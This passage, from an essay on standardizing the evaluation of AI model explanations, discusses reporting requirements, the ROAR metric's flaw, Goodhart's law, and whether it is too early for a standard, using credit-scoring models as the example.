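| Checks | Scores for random explanations, for the model with random weights, and for a reference model |
| Known weaknesses | Income and debt-to-income ratio are correlated |

For a language model's self-explanation, the report would also need the full prompts, the sampling settings, and the grader's instructions and model version.

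A bank may be unable to publish its model or its applicants' data. It could let a second laboratory query the model under a confidentiality agreement. It could also publish invented applications with their scores, so that everyone else could at least check the software. Outsiders would still have to trust the second laboratory's results on the real applications.

### Is it too early for a standard?

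Better reporting alone would not make laboratories use the same metric, and there are reasonable arguments for letting them choose their own. A NIST outline for an international standard on AI testing avoids prescribing particular methods because the methods are changing so fast. Zeuner and Couvreur add that writing a standard can take much longer than an AI product lasts.

ROAR, the test that retrains a model after removing pixels, shows how standardizing a test could go wrong. Hooker and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a remedy for unfamiliar inputs, and it would have been a sensible choice for a standard in 2020. In 2023, Song and colleagues found that blurring an explanation usually improved its ROAR score. If ROAR had become the standard, laboratories might by then have bought equipment for it, regulators might have written it into guidance, and companies with good scores would have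 had reason to defend it. Comparing results between laboratories would not have revealed the flaw, because they would all have shared it and agreed with one another.

A standard would also give developers a target. Marks reports that NIST's draft discusses Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can stop being useful once people aim for it. A vendor that needs a deletion area below 0.3 to sell its product will train its explanations to meet that threshold, even if that makes them no more faithful. Marks also warns that managers may take a passing score to mean they have dealt with the risk.

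One reply is that developers already optimize for metrics and, without a standard, can choose the metric after seeing the scores. A fixed procedure would at least remove that choice. A NIST report (2026) lists testing methods and metrics among the areas where people have urgently called for standards, and EURAMET's 2025 topic attributes slow progress on technical standards for AI testing to the lack of generally accepted metrics.

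Standards bodies can also reduce the risks by requiring several metrics of different kinds, setting a date to review each metric, and keeping some reference models secret, as NIST does with the test data in AITE. Vendors would find it harder to train for a secret model, but they could still learn something about it by taking the test often enough.

Zeuner and Couvreur suggest a way to start before a standard exists. The company that pays for the test lists the properties its product should have, and an accredited body checks whether it has them. A bank might promise that correcting the factors listed in a letter will bring the applicant below the cutoff, and have a laboratory test 200 letters. The bank might promise only what it knows it can deliver, so the list should be public and affected customers should have some say in it.

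The objections are weak against standards for terms, reports and reference models, because a laboratory that later adopts a better metric can still use these standards. They are much stronger against a single required metric with a pass mark. A sensible order would be to agree on the reporting rules and then send the same model and explanations to about ten laboratories. The results would show how large the reproducibility limit is and which settings a later standard would have to specify.
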